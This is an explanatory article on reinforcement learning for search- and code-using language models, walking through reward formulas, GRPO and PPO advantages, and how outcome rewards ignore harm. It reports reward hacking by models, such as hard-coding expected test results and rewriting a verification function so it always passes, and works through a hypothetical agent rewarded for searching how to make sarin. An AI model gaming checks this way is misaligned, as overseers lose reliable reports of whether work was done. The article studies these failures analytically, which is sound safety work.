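# Reward hacking and optimisation pressure in reinforcement learning on language models that use tools

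## How reinforcement learning teaches a language model to use tools

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers have applied it at scale to large language models, which write text one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time, since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. They first used it to make chatbots more helpful, later to improve models' mathematics and programming, and now also to teach models to use tools. A tool call is text that makes outside software act, such as a search query or a shell command. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 training frameworks for tool use, of which ten taught models to search and eight taught them to run code.

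Reinforcement learning for tool use usually rewards a model only for completing the task. The model may therefore earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or it may complete the task properly but cause harm that the score doesn't measure.

### A question that takes several searches

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family to search a copy of Wikipedia while answering questions. One example question was which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born in. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search tool guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

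The search-trained model first wrote that it had to identify the singer, and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The passage it received named Britney Spears. The model then wrote that it needed her birthplace, searched for that, and received a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before giving the correct answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, but the model's text reads more like confusion. The model wrote that Spears comes from McComb, Mississippi, and in the same sentence set out to find which city and state that is.

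Ordinary software runs the searches that the model writes. The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, its queries and its final answer between different pairs of markers. When the model writes the marker that closes a query, the software halts the model, sends the query to the search engine, pastes the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence admitting a mistake, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four actions. A search agent is a language model that decides in this way when to search, what to search for and when to answer.

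### The objective

A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, as the survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, sets out, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. One complete attempt, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer, is a trajectory. A search agent's trajectory includes the passages that the search engine returned, and the model did not write those. Its probability is therefore a product of two kinds of factor:

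$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \prod_{\text{model's tokens}} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\times\; \prod_{\text{searches}} P(\text{passages} \mid \text{query})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the trajectory, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ everything before that token, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$. Training can change the first product but not the second, which the search engine determines.

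The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number assigned to the finished trajectory. Jin and colleagues used an outcome reward, which scores the final answer and not the steps leading to it. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Nearly all frameworks also leave the final reward undiscounted, so a correct answer after three searches gets the same reward as a correct answer after one.

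Training then looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x; R)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x; R) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x; R)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward: the average score over questions $x$ from the training set $D$ and over the trajectories that the policy produces for them with the search engine $R$ available. The second term restrains the first. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

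$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x; R)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x; R)}\right]$$

It equals zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the policy often produces text that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises that drift. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase reward.

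Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers who train models for reasoning against checkable answers have removed the penalty entirely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on tool use in mathematics, also omits it. When the penalty is used, it increases with the size of the change in probabilities, whether or not the change is an improvement.

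### From one score to many probabilities

A trajectory may run to hundreds of tokens and end in a single number. Two algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dominate current practice in turning that number into changes to individual token probabilities. Both let a recent snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, produce a batch of trajectories, which the reward function then scores. Both assign each token an advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. They then adjust the weights to increase, averaged over the tokens,

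$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; R)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; R)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the snapshot generated it, so it starts at 1. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability raises the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$; if it is negative, lowering the probability does so until the ratio falls to $1-\varepsilon$. Beyond these points the objective is flat, and the token no longer contributes to the update. Jin and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 and trained for 500 steps. Clipping limits how far one batch moves the policy, but it doesn't limit the total change over training, because each new batch starts from a new snapshot.

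The algorithms differ in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the final reward from every point in the text. With the settings that Jin and colleagues chose, and leaving the KL penalty aside, a token's advantage is the trajectory's reward minus the prediction at that token. PPO can therefore assign different advantages to different steps in the same trajectory. In the fragrance example, a good value function would predict success with some confidence once the passage naming McComb was retrieved, so the unnecessary third search would receive little credit.

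GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same question (five, in *Search-R1*) and uses the group's average reward as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, and dividing by the standard deviation puts groups on a common scale. Training makes trajectories with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all five succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the mean, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. Lambert points out that the scaling introduces a bias, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts had the same result. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason.

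Every token that the model wrote in trajectory $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. Under GRPO, the third search about McComb therefore gets as much credit as the two that found the answer, and a sensible query in a failed attempt is penalised as much as the error that caused the failure. Much of this evens out over many attempts, because a step that makes no difference to success will appear in both good and bad trajectories. The net effect is to reinforce whatever tends to accompany a high score.

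Neither PPO nor GRPO was clearly better in experiments by Jin and colleagues. When they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, its average exact-match score over seven test sets was 0.431 with PPO and 0.350 with GRPO. When they started from the instruction-tuned version, GRPO scored slightly higher, 0.396 to 0.385. GRPO learned faster in their runs, but its reward sometimes collapsed late in training.

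### Leaving the retrieved text out

The model did not generate the retrieved passages in a trajectory, so in the product above they fall in the part that does not depend on $\theta$. A naive implementation would still raise the probability of their tokens whenever the attempt succeeded, in effect training the model to reproduce Wikipedia text. Jin and colleagues therefore multiply each token's contribution by a mask, 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the search engine supplied, and apply the same mask to the KL penalty. Lambert describes such masking as a standard detail of training for tool use.

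Without the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 0.431 to 0.343. Even with the mask, the model reads the retrieved passages and conditions its next words on them, so training still shapes what it does with them.

With these pieces in place, a model can learn to search without seeing a demonstration. *ReSearch* (2025) likewise used GRPO with no supervised examples of reasoning steps. In *Search-R1*, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter over about the first 100 steps as it dropped filler, then longer as it searched more often and the reward rose. Its final average score was 0.431, compared with 0.304 for a fixed pipeline that retrieves passages once and then answers, and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. The model searched more because searching led to correct answers, although the reward included nothing for searching itself.

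### What instruction tuning had already taught

Many of these experiments start from an instruction-tuned model. After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues documents. Lambert notes that such a model, asked for the capital of France, may continue with a list of similar questions. Developers first train it to imitate good answers, token by token. Usually they then train it on human preferences by rewarding whole responses that people would be likely to prefer. "Instruction-tuned" here covers both stages.

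Models' habit of refusing requests comes from this period, when developers used early preference training to make them harmless as well as helpful. The resulting models decline many dangerous requests, but they can also refuse harmless ones. Some chat models of 2023 would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently reacting to the word, although Lambert partly blames system prompts and the guidelines behind the training data.

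This training mostly concerned how to reply to a person, and covered much less about when to call a tool or what to send to it. Yang and Padarha's group say that instruction tuning never established the ability to act through tools. The *Search-R1* comparisons give this some support. Jin and colleagues used two published prompting methods to have the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model search as it reasoned. It averaged 0.239 and 0.206, worse than the fixed pipeline's 0.304, but reached 0.385 after reinforcement learning. At 14 billion parameters, however, one of the two prompting methods beat the fixed pipeline, 0.310 to 0.281, so larger models seem to already have more of this skill before reinforcement learning. These models also date from 2024. Developers can add examples of tool use to the imitation stage, which according to Lambert teaches the format of a call and the choice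 of tool, and use reinforcement learning to teach the model to succeed at long tasks.

In *Search-R1*, instruction-tuned models learned faster than untuned models but finished with similar training rewards. The reward was an exact-match score on factual questions, which gave no credit for other behaviours that instruction tuning had taught, such as refusal.

### Reward hacking and side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to describe two ways in which a badly chosen objective leads to harm. The first is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can cover the mess with something opaque or switch off its own camera, and collect the reward while the office is still dirty. The second is a side effect. The robot really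 does clean the office, but it knocks over a vase because the shortest route runs through it. Here the reward measured cleanliness correctly but didn't account for the vase.

There are many examples of reward hacking by language models. *RH-Detect* (2026) covers forms that include padding an output with features that a grader likes (superlatives in a recommendation letter), passing a check without solving the task (hard-coding the expected results of a clustering program), and tampering with the grader itself (rewriting a verification function so that it always passes). A near-synonym, "specification gaming", refers to behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but defeats its purpose. The term also applies when the objective is a written instruction and no training is under way.

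Authors disagree about how broadly to define "reward hacking". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reserves the term for shortcuts that raise the reward without completing the intended task, and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) uses it in much the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts the exploitation of omissions, including neglect of any unmeasured quality, though it warns against combining such different mechanisms into one rate. The broader usage has a reasonable basis, since Amodei and colleagues trace both problems to a wrong objective function.

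Hacks and side effects need different remedies, though. A better grader stops a hack because the trick no longer earns reward, but it doesn't stop a side effect, because the grader was already right about what it graded. Suppose the fragrance agent finds a web page listing the test's answers and copies one. That would be a hack, and blocking the page would end it. If the agent instead researches the question properly but includes a private detail about its user in a query, the answer is correct and deserves its reward. Only a change in what the reward measures would discourage the leak.

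"Reward hacking" therefore has only its narrow sense below. "Side effect" has a slightly wider sense than usual. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as changes to the environment that the user neither expects nor wants. That definition suits a robot that might break a vase, but a search agent may change almost nothing around it and still issue a harmful query or write a harmful answer. The term here therefore covers any consequence of a model's behaviour that matters to people and is not part of the reward.

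## What tool-use rewards pay for and what they leave out

Jin and colleagues used only an exact-match reward in *Search-R1*. They left out a term for correct formatting because their models already followed the required structure. Other groups started with a similar outcome reward and added terms, usually to correct faults in how their models used tools.

### The purpose of each added term

Models often answer from memory when they should look something up. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by splitting training into two stages. The first stage used 350 questions and gave each trajectory a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once and another 0.5 for correct format. The format rules included a ban on making up search results. Correct answers received no reward at this stage, so the model learned to call the search engine before it was rewarded for searching well.

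The second stage used about 8,100 questions and dropped the search bonus. The reward was the answer's F1 score, minus 2 points for a format error. F1 is twice the number of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share, divided by the total number of words in both. It is less strict than exact matching. If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", then "born in McComb, Mississippi" fails an exact match but has an F1 score of 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. However, the wrong city, "Jackson, Mississippi", still scores 0.5. *ReSearch* also combines F1 with a format reward.

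Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (ARPO), wanted to assign credit to individual steps more precisely. They measured how uncertain a model was about its next token and found that uncertainty rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result. ARPO therefore generates extra branches from these points. If two branches share everything up to a search result and only one reaches the right answer, the tokens after the split get different advantages, while the shared tokens in effect get the average of the two.

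ARPO's reward function scores only whole trajectories, although Yang, Padarha and colleagues describe the method as giving partial rewards for reasoning and tool-use steps. A badly formatted trajectory gets −1 and a well-formatted wrong one gets 0. A correct one gets its accuracy score, plus 0.1 if the model used both search and Python, to encourage models to combine tools. Credit for parts of a trajectory comes entirely from how ARPO calculates advantages.

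*StepSearch* (2025) rewards each round of searching for the information gained, deducts for redundancy, and gives a further reward when queries match a set of reference keywords. This is closer to assessing the query itself than anything in *Search-R1* or ARPO. But the reward measures only whether a query is useful, and a harmful query can also match the keywords and bring back new information.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, had the opposite worry from Song's group, namely that models search too much. When they retrained the 7-billion-parameter *Search-R1* model, it made 3.7 searches per question on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Searches cost time and money, and Wang and colleagues argue that heavy use of them also keeps a model from developing its own reasoning. They multiplied the correctness reward by a factor that falls as the number of tool calls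 $m$ rises. In the version for PPO,

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} \times \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls, 4 in the search experiments. A correct answer is worth 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer is worth 0 however few searches the model made. That is the reason for multiplying: when Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead, the model raised its reward by calling fewer tools without getting the answer right.

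Their version for GRPO compares the number of tool calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt at the same question. On HotpotQA it cut searches from 3.74 to 1.01 per question, and exact-match accuracy fell from 0.380 to 0.366. Accuracy fell more in a preliminary experiment with code, from 26.7% to 20.0% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Rewards for models that run code tend to be even simpler. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write and run Python while solving competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It gave no reward for code that runs, to limit reward hacking and leave the model free to try different approaches. By the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code anyway. *ToRL* (2025) uses the same scores and an optional deduction of 0.5 for code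 that fails to run, since working code tends to go with correct answers, but its default experiments omit the deduction. Even when included, the deduction would not penalise a script that deleted a user's files, provided it ran without errors.

### The same attempts under different rewards

The table below shows how each formula scores the same three attempts at one question: a correct answer after three tool calls, a completely wrong answer after three tool calls, and a refusal in ordinary prose with no tool calls. Only the first two attempts use the correct format.

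| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search-R1* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *R1-Searcher*, first stage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *R1-Searcher*, second stage | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| ARPO | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *OTC*, PPO version | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| *ReTool* | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Refusal scores lowest in every row, sometimes tied with the wrong answer. Part of the penalty is for format. A refusal placed inside the expected tags (the markers around reasoning, queries and answers) would score 0 under ARPO and in the second stage of *R1-Searcher*, the same as a wrong answer.

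If one of the three calls in the correct attempt had been a harmful search, none of the scores in that column would change. *OTC* does penalise searches, but only by how many there are, so a correct answer reached with one harmful query scores 0.87, while a correct answer reached with two harmless queries scores 0.71.

### A reward with six levels

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested two additions to the *Search-R1* reward. One was a format term, worth 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the size of the model, which they included because a query outside its tags never reaches the search engine. For a 3-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, the format term raised the average score under PPO from 0.303 to 0.389. The paper concludes that the term helps consistently, but scores rose in five of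 the six comparisons that started from untuned models and in only three of the six that started from instruction-tuned ones.

The other addition was a retrieval term, which gave an extra 0.1 when the final answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the correct answer. This was meant to ensure that a good search would earn some reward even if the model misread the result. Average scores fell in three of four comparisons. Jin, Yoon and colleagues concluded that the outcome reward already teaches models to write effective queries.

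Yang and colleagues included both terms when they trained search agents to study their safety. They describe their set-up as the simplest common denominator of *Search-R1*, *R1-Searcher* and ARPO, though the reward has six levels:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid tags | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, invalid tags | 0.8 |
| Incorrect answer, valid tags, correct answer present in a retrieved passage | 0.3 |
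| Incorrect answer, valid tags, correct answer absent from the retrieved passages | 0.2 |
| Incorrect answer, invalid tags | 0.1 |
| No answer found, invalid tags | 0.0 |

Tags are valid when they follow the sequence of reasoning, searching and answering. A search that leads to a wrong answer therefore still scores 0.2 or 0.3 if the model formats everything properly. A plain refusal with no tags scores zero because the scoring software gives zero to any text in which it can't find an answer. A refusal inside the answer tags would count as an incorrect answer and score at least 0.1.

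### Five attempts at one question

Suppose a model is being trained with this reward on the question "In what year did chemists first make the nerve agent used in the 1995 Tokyo subway attack?" The agent was sarin, and the answer is 1938. GRPO samples five attempts, the same number Yang and colleagues used.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the attack, then for the history of sarin, and answers 1938 | 1.0 | +1.19 |
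| Searches for how to make sarin, notices the date in a passage, and answers 1938 | 1.0 | +1.19 |
| Retrieves a passage that gives 1938, but answers 1939 | 0.3 | −0.48 |
| Retrieves nothing useful and answers 1945 | 0.2 | −0.72 |
| Refuses in plain prose to discuss nerve agents | 0.0 | −1.19 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.42, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1.0 − 0.5) / 0.42, or 1.19. All the model's tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so the tokens in the query about making sarin get +1.19, the same as those in the harmless query about sarin's history.

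PPO would not distinguish the two queries by harm either, because its value function predicts the final reward, which harm does not affect. A harmful query would get credit according to how much it improved the chance of a correct answer. If it returned instructions for making sarin along with a good historical summary, it might get more credit than the harmless query.

Training discourages the refusal most. That is reasonable for this question, because someone who asks for a date in the history of chemistry should get one. But a justified refusal in the same format would also score 0.0.

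### Harm is missing from the data too

Yang and colleagues trained their models on HotpotQA (about 91,000 questions) and Natural Questions (about 307,000). These are ordinary factual questions that seldom give a model reason to search for something dangerous. The sarin example therefore shows what the reward would do if a harmful query led to the right answer. It isn't evidence that this happened often, or at all, in the training runs.

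Harm is thus absent from both the reward and the training questions. The difference matters for any fix, because the reward determines what training does with a harmful query the model has written, while the training questions largely determine how often it writes one.

A developer might add a harm term but keep the harmless questions. If none of the five attempts contains anything harmful, the term has the same value in all of them and cancels out of the advantages. However, Yang and colleagues found that a graded penalty could pick up enough variation among queries for harmless questions to affect the advantages.

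Suppose the developer adds harmful requests to the training and keeps the six-level reward. One of the requests that Yang and colleagues used for testing asks for step-by-step instructions for laundering money. It has no short reference answer to match exactly, so the model cannot earn either of the top two rewards. The remaining differences in reward depend mostly on format. A model that searched and then wrote the instructions inside the proper tags would get 0.2, while a plain refusal would get 0.0. Training on such requests would favour compliance because of a term that designers added to make search queries readable by software.

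Yang and colleagues made neither change in their main training runs. Any effect of those runs on how the models responded to harmful requests came from what the models learned from harmless questions.

### Why designers choose these rewards

An exact match takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time, and lets anybody check the score. Learned reward models, neural networks trained to predict how good a response is, have these advantages to a lesser degree. Jin and colleagues avoided them because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and because retraining a reward model adds computation and complexity. *R-Search* (2025) uses rules for similar reasons, citing the high cost and possible bias of reward models trained on human feedback.

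*CodeScaler* (2026) shows how much extra work a learned reward can require. Most reinforcement learning for programming runs the model's code against tests and records a pass or a fail, which catches syntax errors automatically. *CodeScaler* replaces the tests with a learned scorer, which gives more detailed feedback but may score plausible-looking code highly even when it contains syntax errors. Its training procedure therefore has to extract the code carefully, check its syntax before scoring it, and penalise responses that fail the check.

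Outcome rewards also work well for the task they measure. Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a code tool, and it solved 67.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after 400 training steps, while reinforcement learning without the tool reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps. A designer who cares mainly about accuracy therefore has little incentive to complicate the reward.

Outcome rewards are also attractive because they avoid arguments about method. Two people might disagree over whether a search was sensible and still agree that the final answer was correct. Harm is harder to agree on. A query about how to make sarin could come from someone planning an attack or from a student of chemical-weapons history, and it may be impossible to tell which from the wording. A harm term needs a person or a model to judge a very large number of queries, and if those judgements are unreliable,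 it gives the policy a new score to exploit.

### Reward designs in 2026

*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, states that most reinforcement learning for tool use still relies on outcome rewards alone. It argues that this may penalise correct tool calls when the final answer is wrong, so it proposes a separate model to score each call.

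*AdaTIR* (2026) criticises *OTC* for losing accuracy when it reduces tool calls, and reports a method that cut calls by 44.4% on the 2024 AIME problems while improving accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that *OTC*'s target, the fewest calls in any correct attempt, shifts as the policy changes. It adds that an efficiency reward can make all the scores in a group equal, which gives GRPO no learning signal. Both papers aim to discourage unnecessary tool calls, which is different from discouraging harmful ones.

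*MATCH* (September 2026) compares the model's tool calls with a reference list of correct ones. This is stricter than scoring the final answer, because a call with the right arguments but the wrong tool earns nothing. A response that omits a required call gets a fixed penalty. Extra calls that match nothing on the list earn no credit and incur no additional penalty, so a model could make all the right calls, add a harmful one, and keep its full tool reward.

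These are all research systems. Commercial developers seldom publish their reward functions in comparable detail, so the papers can't show which rewards those companies use.

Even in medicine, where mistakes have obvious victims, a recent reward has no separate term for harm. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained a model to diagnose chest X-rays by consulting several specialised programs, each of which makes different mistakes. They begin from the concern that a failing tool could lead to an unsafe clinical decision. Their reward has three parts:

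- The main part is $1 - (\hat p - y)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the model's estimated probability of disease and $y$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The model gets this part only if it obtained at least one valid tool result.
- A second part adds 0.1 when the model is right and the majority of the tools it consulted are wrong, and subtracts 0.1 when the reverse is true.
- The last part adds 0.1 for correct format.

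Greater accuracy should prevent some harm, so the outcome and the patient's safety overlap more here than they do for a search agent. But the main term treats opposite errors of the same size alike. It is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36, whether the model gives a patient with the disease a probability of 0.2 or a healthy patient a probability of 0.8. The score ignores the fact that the first error could leave an illness untreated, while the second could lead to an unnecessary follow-up test.

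## When optimisation makes an unmeasured harm worse

A reward that leaves out harm doesn't necessarily push a model towards it. The effect depends on how harm relates to the things that the reward does measure. In the sarin example, there are three possibilities:

- Harmful attempts score higher on average. If a search for how to make sarin finds the year more reliably than a search for sarin's history, training favours the harmful search.
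- Harm is unrelated to the score. If both searches find the year equally often, the reward favours neither.
- Harmful attempts score lower. If pages about making sarin seldom give the year, training discourages the harmful search, although nobody designed the reward to do so.

The reward pushes directly towards harm only when harmful attempts score higher than harmless ones. This can be stated more exactly using the training objective, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

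### The policy that maximises the objective

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible policy under this objective. For a single question, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore be the same for every trajectory:

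$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For a search agent, this holds exactly if the search engine always returns the same passages for the same query. The odds between two trajectories $a$ and $b$ are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

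When two trajectories earn the same reward, the best policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, because the exponential factor in those odds equals 1. Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to reach the answer 1938 by searching for sarin's history as by searching for how to make it. Both trajectories score 1.0, so the best policy is also nine times as likely to use the harmless search.

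Unequal rewards can change the odds enormously. In the reward that Yang and colleagues used, correct answers with valid tags and correct answers with invalid tags differ by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, that difference multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. At $\beta = 0.001$, it multiplies them by $e^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{86}$. *Search-R1* used $\beta = 0.001$, and so did *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

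Real training stops far short of this optimum because it lasts a few hundred steps, clipping limits each step, and the algorithm can only reinforce trajectories that the model produces. The formula therefore shows the direction of the pressure but not how far a model will move.

### The share of harmful attempts

Harmful attempts include both successes and failures, so the odds between two trajectories don't show how often the model will behave harmfully overall. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if a trajectory is harmful and 0 if not, and let $w(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The share of harmful trajectories then changes by

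$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(h, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues present the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound on the change in safety, but under their definitions it equals the change. The covariance is positive when harm tends to rise with reward, zero when the two are independent, and negative when harm tends to fall as reward rises.

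Suppose the reference model makes a harmful query in 10% of its attempts at a question, its harmless attempts succeed 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best policy would then have these shares of harmful attempts:

| Success rate of harmful attempts | Harmful share at β = 1 | Harmful share at β = 0.1 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
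| 20% | 8.1% | 5.3% |

The figures barely change below $\beta = 0.1$, because the wrong answers have almost disappeared by that point and the correct ones remain in their original proportions. Under a pass-or-fail reward, harm can therefore increase only moderately at the optimum if harmless attempts also succeed fairly often. Harmful trajectories would dominate only if they could reach a reward that no harmless trajectory could.

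With more than two reward levels, optimisation can reduce harm at first and then increase it as the pressure grows. This happens when most harmful attempts score badly but a few score higher than any harmless one. A short test early in training could therefore miss the increase.

Even when outputs earn equal rewards, training may not preserve their original odds in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with simple language models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Training used a pass-or-fail reward with a KL term and started from eight random base models. In every run, nearly all outputs became valid, but their variety collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty only opposes. A harmful query that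 doesn't affect the score could therefore become common in one training run and vanish in another, even though the reward doesn't systematically favour it.

### When omitted attributes compete with rewarded ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more pessimistic result. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, such as a video platform's revenue and its users' well-being. A robot's reward depends on only some of these attributes. More of any attribute is better for the person, but a constraint limits how much of them all the world can contain at once.

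Their example is a platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the platform starts with 3 units each of revenue and quality, and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18. If the reward includes only revenue and quality, early optimisation may help, since utility reaches its maximum of 20 when each attribute is 5. But the reward is highest when revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

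The general argument works the same way. For any level of utility, there is a highest-reward state in which the person still has at least that much. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly, which relaxes the constraint, and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The new state has a higher reward, so the person's utility in it must be below the chosen level. Full optimisation therefore leaves the person below that level, however low it was.

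The result depends on several assumptions:

- All attributes compete for a shared resource, so reducing an omitted one makes room for more of a rewarded one.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do very serious damage.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level of utility. Diminishing returns can ensure this.
- The reward stays fixed, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

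Search training clearly meets one condition, since its reward is fixed and omits harm. The assumption of a shared resource is much more doubtful here. A search for the history of sarin and a search for how to make it each use one of the agent's four actions, so choosing the harmful query frees nothing that could improve the answer. An agent can answer most ordinary questions, such as the one about Britney Spears's birthplace, as accurately as possible without any harmful search.

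Yang and colleagues argue that the reward conflicts with instruction tuning. The reward favours queries that closely repeat the request, while instruction tuning taught models to turn harmful requests into safer queries. As their models trained, accuracy on ordinary questions rose and queries for harmful requests became less safe, but this doesn't show that the models had to give up safety to gain accuracy. When the group added a penalty for harmful queries, safety recovered with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that any trade-off between the two is weak.

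Refusing harmful requests would compete with earning reward if the training set contained such requests and rewarded answers to them, because a model can't both refuse a request and fulfil it. But these training sets contained ordinary factual questions. Training also stopped long before the reward reached its maximum, so the theorem doesn't imply that search training must end in harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways to avoid this harm. If the robot holds constant every attribute that the reward omits, increasing a suitably chosen reward also increases utility. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond.

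### Hackable rewards

A more general question is whether any incomplete reward can be safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy, the reward that training uses, with the true reward, which reflects everything the designer wants. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected totals under the two rewards, the pair is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

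$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The definition covers side effects as well as exploits because it compares only total rewards, not how the policies achieved them.

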